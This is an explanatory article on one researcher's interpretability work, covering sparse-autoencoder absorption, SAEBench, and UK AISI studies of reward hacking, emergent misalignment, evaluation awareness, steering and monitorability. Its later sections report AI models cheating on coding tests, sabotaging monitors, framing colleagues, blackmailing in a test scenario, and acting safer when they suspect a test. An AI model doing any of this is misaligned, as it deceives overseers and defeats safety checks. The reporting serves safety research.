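| Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.37 |
| Yes | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.37 |

The last two rows come from a more realistic version in which the parent feature varies in strength. A merged latent adds the two features in a fixed ratio, so the parent latent activates weakly to make up any shortfall and turns off when there is none. Absorption also occurred when the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time. A weak penalty then produced mild absorption, and a stronger one turned the parent latent off completely.

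In these examples, absorption disappeared when the encoder and decoder shared their weights, a design Bloom had distrusted in the Othello study. But *Broken Latents*, a later post on which Bloom gave feedback, describes SAEs with shared weights on Gemma 2 2B that still seemed to have absorption or something like it. Shared weights also fail in toy examples when the SAE has fewer latents than there are features, and nobody knows how many features a language model has. The team found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE as well, so dropping the penalty on activity is not enough to prevent it. Any limit on the number of active latents rewards an SAE for using one where it would otherwise need two.

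Another researcher suggested training an SAE against a second network that tries to break the SAE's latents into parts, so that only indivisible latents remain. A member of the absorption team thought this would rely even more on sparsity and on finding one correct decomposition, which the model's activations might not have. They thought it might be better to have many decompositions and a quick way to tell which is useful in a given context.

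### Do SAEs find the model's basic units?

Bloom co-authored *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), which followed his call to check whether separately trained SAEs agree and compared SAEs of different sizes. In the paper, a set of units is canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that there is only one such set, nothing is missing from it, and its members can't be divided further. Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find such a set.

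The team trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and developed a technique called stitching to compare them. They take a latent from a larger SAE and add it to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and is now adding it twice. In that case they remove the matching latents from the smaller SAE to make room. Testing every combination would take too long, so they mostly sort latents by direction, and a GPT-2 latent counts as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7. (A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.)

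By that rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE had no counterpart in the smallest. One of them activates on the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this latent was active, error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere for the smaller SAE and 0.29 higher for the larger one, so the smaller SAE was missing something rather than just describing it more coarsely.

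Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations. In the paper's example of coloured shapes, an SAE with six latents can describe three colours and three shapes, but needs two active latents for a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each pairing, so a blue square needs only one active latent. Bloom had predicted this kind of combination for OthelloGPT. It allows a larger SAE to become sparser without learning anything new.

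To split such combinations into parts, the team trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the latent directions of another SAE. They used the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 SAE and gave the meta-SAE 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital "E".

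Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so much of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists may be in the other 45%. The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size, which supports the view that the latents in large SAEs are partly made up of the ones that small SAEs find.

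These results make it unlikely that training ever larger SAEs will produce a canonical set of features. They don't rule out that such a set exists, and Leask and colleagues say they are unsure whether it does. They studied two models and none of the very largest SAEs. The results also don't show that SAEs are useless. The practical advice is to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task. That is reasonable for exploring a model, but less reassuring for anyone who wants to certify that a model contains no dangerous feature, because the list of features depends on the SAE's size.

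### SAEBench

If the best SAE depends on the task, researchers need to measure performance on tasks. Most of them had been comparing designs by how accurately an SAE rebuilt the activations at a given L0. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, point out that an infinitely wide SAE could in theory score perfectly on this with one active latent per input, while explaining nothing. Bloom was one of the five lead authors, along with Lin and Tigges from Decode Research. Their benchmark has eight measures:

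| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Does the model still predict text well when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction? |
| Automated interpretability | Can a language model describe a latent well enough to predict where it activates? |
| Sparse probing | Does a single latent, or a handful, identify a chosen concept? |
| Absorption | How often do other latents take over the job of a first-letter latent? |
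| RAVEL | Can a researcher change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing the language people speak there? |
| Unlearning | Can a researcher suppress knowledge of hazardous biology and leave other knowledge intact? |
| Spurious correlation removal | If a classifier for professions has also learned to rely on gender, does deleting a few gender latents correct it? |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Does deleting the latents for one category leave the probes for other categories unharmed? |

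The team trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, with between about 4,000 and 65,000 latents and L0 from 20 to 1,000. The wide range of L0 matters because many scores depend on sparsity, so a new design can look better just because someone tested it at a favorable L0.

Better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably lead to better results on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, designed to reduce absorption, were slightly worse than other designs at reconstruction for a given sparsity. Yet at typical sparsity they did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption, and their lead in separating concepts grew as the SAEs got larger.

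The benchmark ranks SAEs against each other but does not show that they are worth using. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks, which they kept to cover a broad range of abilities.

### The wider dispute over SAEs

Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. Its interpretability team found that classifiers built on a few SAE latents were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests of unfamiliar kinds. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

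Probes are best suited to detecting known concepts, because someone has already decided what to look for and collected labelled examples. In the Othello exchange, Bloom had given a different reason for using SAEs, that they need no labels and can show researchers things they did not expect. Probes outperforming SAEs at detection doesn't refute that, but it removes one of the easier ways to prove that SAEs are useful, and discoveries are much harder to score.

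In 2026 some researchers questioned whether activations needed untangling at all. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAEs do, and used neurons directly to trace circuits. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known evidence for superposition. In his view, most neurons that seem to have several functions have one function that has branched out. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

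Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He warned that the figure depends on what counts as a single job. Researchers must similarly decide how finely to divide concepts when they choose the size of an SAE, although neurons, unlike SAE features, are part of the model and do not change with the analyst's settings.

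His colleagues, led by Bloom's former Decode collaborator Curt Tigges, then deleted the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of a 35-billion-parameter model, and its loss rose by only 2.9% (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). A critic writing as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 models, allowing the same rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, and in the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed rose about twentyfold. The number matters more than the share to a person trying to follow the computation, who has to read the neurons one by one.

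In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) offer a possible explanation for how neurons can be useful even though they seem to respond to unrelated inputs. They looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron adds "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

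In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but they usually detected harmful text less well than probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples. These results concern MLPs, whereas Bloom trained most of his SAEs on the residual stream. The residual stream has no neurons, so researchers still need another method to break it down.

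## 2025–2026: White-box methods and oversight at the UK AI Security Institute

Bloom built tools at Decode Research for anyone who wanted to look inside a model. He now works at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on whether people can trust the tests and monitoring they use to judge a model's safety. His team there was first called White Box Evaluations, then White Box Control, and is now called Model Transparency. White-box methods examine or change a model's internals, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. The team's first two names referred only to white-box methods, but it now uses both.

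The team aims to keep evaluations and monitoring reliable as models become less transparent, according to UK AISI's 2026 job advert *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*. Its members study why oversight is getting harder, experiment on open models, and help review developers' safety arguments. Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher at the institute, advises them. The team has also worked on models that deliberately underperform in tests, and in December 2025 it published a comparison of ten ways to detect this, according to UK AISI.

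### Questions for outside researchers

In August 2025 Bloom posted a list of open problems for the Alignment Project, through which the institute supports outside research on alignment. The longest part of the list, which also appears in UK AISI's *Interpretability*, is about detecting lies. Researchers can train a linear probe to separate true statements from false ones, but the probe may track the model's confidence or its representation of what the user believes, rather than an intention to deceive. Bloom asked whether there is a mechanism that a model must use to lie, and how well detectors would still work if developers trained models against them, perhaps by accident.

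The work on SAEs raised several questions. One was how to deal with the "holes" that sparsity leaves in latents, which Bloom's team had found in its work on absorption. Another was whether SAEs would still be useful if models stopped reasoning in words, since researchers mostly interpret a latent by highlighting the words that activate it. A very capable model might also use concepts that no person has. Bloom suggested practising on superhuman chess programs and models of biology, where researchers may already be able to find such concepts.

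The remaining questions on the list were whether researchers could edit a model's beliefs during a test, for instance so that it no longer thinks it is being tested, and whether they could use its internals to find situations in which it would behave maliciously, so that developers could train it on them. No method for editing a model's internals had yet proved reliable.

Bloom co-authored a benchmark for one part of this search. *ContextBench* (2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests how well a method can write fluent text that activates a chosen latent as strongly as possible. The 205 latents come from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama models. They vary in how often they activate and in whether they respond to a few words or a whole paragraph. Existing methods had difficulty combining strong activation with fluent text.

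### Reward hacking and emergent misalignment

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards results such as code that passes its tests. A model may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging work, which is known as emergent misalignment. Outsiders had neither the models nor the training details, so Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce the result with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026).

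The team wanted a "model organism", a system that is easy to study and might teach researchers about a more dangerous one. Charlie Steiner's doubt about MemoryDT applies here too, because nobody yet has the dangerous model to compare it with. To address this, they copied a training process that could plausibly produce such a model in real life.

They used two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. They trained the models to solve hard programming problems in an environment with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In the other, the prompt didn't mention the loopholes, but the team had first trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts about them.

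All four models learned to cheat in the first version, at most of the settings the team tried. In the second, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers afterwards, in the runs without a KL penalty (explained below).

| Source of the hints | Model | General questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague | Overall |
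|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Olmo 7B | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% | 6.4% |
| Prompt | GPT-OSS 20B | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% | 12.8% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
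| Documents | Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 5.7% |

The overall scores equal the sum of the four results divided by six. The team had dropped two of Anthropic's six evaluations as unsuitable for open models, and the average seems to count them as zeros. Dividing by four instead would make the highest score about 19%.

Either way, the misalignment is inconsistent. The 65% comes from one evaluation in one run, and a second run that differed only in its random seed scored 39%. The 7B model also became more misaligned when the team repeated the training with the loopholes closed, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from cheating. The result for Olmo 32B is firmer, because it scored significantly higher than the same model trained with the loopholes closed. But its score had already risen after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning, and Anthropic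 had not seen this early rise in its own models.

The study also turned up something the team had not been looking for. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so that training maximises

reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where KL measures how much the two models' predictions differ and β sets the size of the penalty. With β at 0, the models that cheated tended to mention it in their chain of thought. With β at 0.02, they more often wrote out a genuine attempt at the problem and then cheated anyway. One possible reason is that the penalty covers the reasoning as well as the answer, so it costs less to leave the reasoning alone and change only the answer.

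Golechha and colleagues had compared only a couple of pairs of runs, so they did not claim this as an established effect. A LessWrong reader later deleted the reasoning from 20 samples of a model the team had released, and it still cheated in all 20, so in those samples it did not need its written reasoning to cheat.

The team suspected that three loopholes were too easy to memorise, and that a greater variety would force models to learn a more general habit of cheating. They had also tested no model larger than 120 billion parameters, and their training was shorter and simpler than a commercial developer's. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes another attempt that produced cheating without serious misalignment. Anthropic's result may be real but depend on training details that nobody outside the company knows.

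### Steering against evaluation awareness

In one experiment in the March study, telling a misaligned model that it was in an evaluation reduced its bad behaviour more than telling it to act ethically. The samples were small, but the concern is serious because a test overstates a model's safety if the model behaves better when it recognises the test.

Anthropic had tried to deal with this by steering. Researchers give the model one text that describes an evaluation and another that describes real use, then subtract one set of activations from the other. The result is a vector v, which they add to the model's activations x during a test:

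v = x(evaluation) − x(real use)

x′ = x + αv

A negative α should make the model act more as though the situation were real. If it then behaves worse, its earlier, better behavior may have been due to its awareness of the test.

In April 2026 Bloom's team repeated the experiment on GLM-5, a large open-weight model that had shown signs of gaming alignment tests a month earlier. They used a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone, and steered every layer at once. They also tested the model on mathematics and tool use to check that steering had not broken it.

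For comparison, they made vectors from sentences that had nothing to do with evaluations. One pair differed only in whether a woman put a book on the top or bottom shelf. According to *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary by Smith, the vector from this pair changed the rate of blackmail about as much as the one for evaluations. GLM-5 usually resorted to blackmail when steered towards "bottom shelf", but when steered towards "top shelf" it often remarked that it was being tested and did not blackmail anyone.

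Steering with bookshelf vectors probably changes GLM-5's behaviour because a large push in almost any direction disturbs many things at once, including whatever determines whether the model resorts to blackmail. A change in behaviour after steering is therefore weak evidence about evaluation awareness unless it is clearly larger than the changes a range of unrelated vectors can produce. Bloom and Bailey could check their intervention on MemoryDT against decoy objects whose effect they could predict, but there is no such check for GLM-5.

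The team still thought Anthropic's experiments had probably revealed real gaming of tests. Its own study covered one model in one scenario, and stronger steering did not always have a stronger effect. The team also tried vectors meant to change the model's representation of a test's purpose, instead of whether it was being tested. Early results suggested that these worked at least as well.

### Models that mention the test

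Some models write in their chain of thought that they may be in a test. In May 2026 Aranguri and Bloom published *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, a joint study by Goodfire and the institute that measured how often open-weight models do this. They tested the models on about 19 benchmarks, including several sets of harmful requests, and used another language model to find such remarks. According to a follow-up study, *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, about 3–6% of responses contained one, and the models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those responses.

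These figures imply only a small error in a benchmark's overall score. If 6% of responses are 18 points more likely to be refusals, the average refusal rate rises by 0.06 × 18, or about 1.1 points. At the low end, it rises by 0.03 × 3, or about 0.1 points. But newer models make these remarks more often. Olmo 3.1, which differs from Olmo 3 only by about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, made them nearly twice as often.

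The follow-up used 444 prompts to trace the habit through Olmo's training. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the model's chains of thought mentioned a test. The rate rose when the model learned to imitate answers written by DeepSeek-R1, which isn't surprising, since 21% of a sample of those answers contained such remarks. It fell when the model next learned from pairs of better and worse answers, then rose by about half during reinforcement learning.

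It is less certain that noticing a test makes a model refuse. A crude harmful request is easy both to recognise as a test and to refuse, so the two could occur together without one causing the other. When another team inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of eight open-weight models, or removed them, the answers changed only slightly. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes models that think their abilities are being tested from those that think their safety is, and treats the link with refusal as a correlation.

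Another problem, raised by a reader of the follow-up, is that some of the flagged remarks, such as "Maybe they're testing the AI's boundaries", express suspicion of a user, which is a sensible reaction to a harmful request. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. White-box methods could help detect such cases. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of six open-weight models, a probe built from simple pairs of contrasting texts also worked on benchmarks it had not been built for.

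### *Loss of Oversight*

In May 2026, the team covered these problems in a broader report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which Bloom co-authored. Drawing on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities, they concluded that people can oversee current models fairly well, but largely because of features that future models may not have. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse.

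| What overseers use | Why it works now | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Models do much of their complex reasoning in readable text | Models may reason in hidden internal states |
| Safety tests | Models have a limited ability to game them | Models increasingly recognise tests and adjust |
| Stored memories and messages | These are in text | Memories may become vectors, or models may keep learning after release |
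| Internal activations | People can interpret some of what they represent | Models may use concepts that people lack |

The team rated how likely and how serious each change would be in the period before AI can do all AI research by itself. They advised developers to track these features, avoid giving them up unnecessarily and invest in alternatives. Taylor, writing for himself, described current oversight as "Not great, not terrible".

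White-box methods are one of the alternatives. Taylor and colleagues called them a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Developers have begun to use linear probes in some products, while more complex tools remain experimental.

One likely reason is that probes take less computation. A probe calculates a single weighted sum, w·x + b, from activations that the model has already computed. In Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, that takes 2,304 multiplications per token. The encoder of an SAE with 16,384 latents takes about 38 million, and someone then has to work out what the active latents mean. A probe is also easier to evaluate, because a developer can count its mistakes on labelled examples and decide when it should raise an alarm. That doesn't help much with deception, because nobody has a large set of labelled examples of it.

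The experts disagreed about how much of this will matter, and UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists several of their disputes. Some expected models that reason in hidden states to replace those that reason in text, which would remove one of the best sources of evidence, but others did not. They also disagreed about whether watching a model's actions would be enough to prevent harm, whether bad behaviour in an artificial scenario is a good guide to behaviour in real use, and whether a model trained to be honest would stay honest outside its training environment.

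### What the institute found by December

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how far people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The team published its measurements on 2 December 2026 in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the team had expected. Bloom is the last of the paper's eight authors.

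In one test, the team measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any reasoning, with difficulty expressed as the time a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra solved 40-minute problems, approximately, while no model the team had tested before got past about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site. This matters because reading a model's reasoning works best when the model has to write it down. Solving a competition problem is not much like planning something harmful, and the times are estimates, but a nearly sevenfold increase is hard to explain by rough estimates alone.

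OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models better at predicting text also reason better without writing anything down. They concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. If the researchers are right, developers will have to work to avoid this side effect of progress.

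### The case for working in government

The December measurements came from pre-release tests of models. The team had previously taken part in such tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to a few trusted partners because it lacks some of the usual safeguards.

When a LessWrong reader asked Bloom to justify what he had said about the team in a job advert, he gave three reasons for working there, as personal views. The first was the institute's potential influence. He argued that if politicians become willing to regulate AI, they will need people who know which rules would work, and Britain could matter a great deal. If they don't, the institute can still make safer choices easier for companies and point out flaws in their safety arguments. The second was his team's standards of evidence. Bloom said that its members write down what they expect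 before an experiment, keep observations separate from conclusions, and ask others to challenge their results. The team's publications support some of this. The March study has "(Some)" in its title because the team only partly reproduced Anthropic's result, and the steering study cast doubt on the method the team had set out to copy.

His third reason was incentives. Staff can't have significant financial conflicts of interest, and many senior people could work at an AI company but have chosen not to, so they have little reason to impress one. He admitted this might be less true of junior colleagues. He thought the pressures to overstate and to understate risks roughly cancelled out.

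This deals with the motives of individuals, but the institute also has its own reason to stay on good terms with developers, because it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision caused concern within the government and the institute. White-box research needs even more cooperation, since a developer has to share a model's internals as well as its answers. All three of the team's studies from the spring used open-weight models, which can be studied without a developer's permission.

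The refusal did not last. The December results include a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, which the institute could hardly have obtained without Anthropic's help. They also include a newer model code-named Derwent, and 凤凰网科技 reported that the institute had not disclosed its developer.
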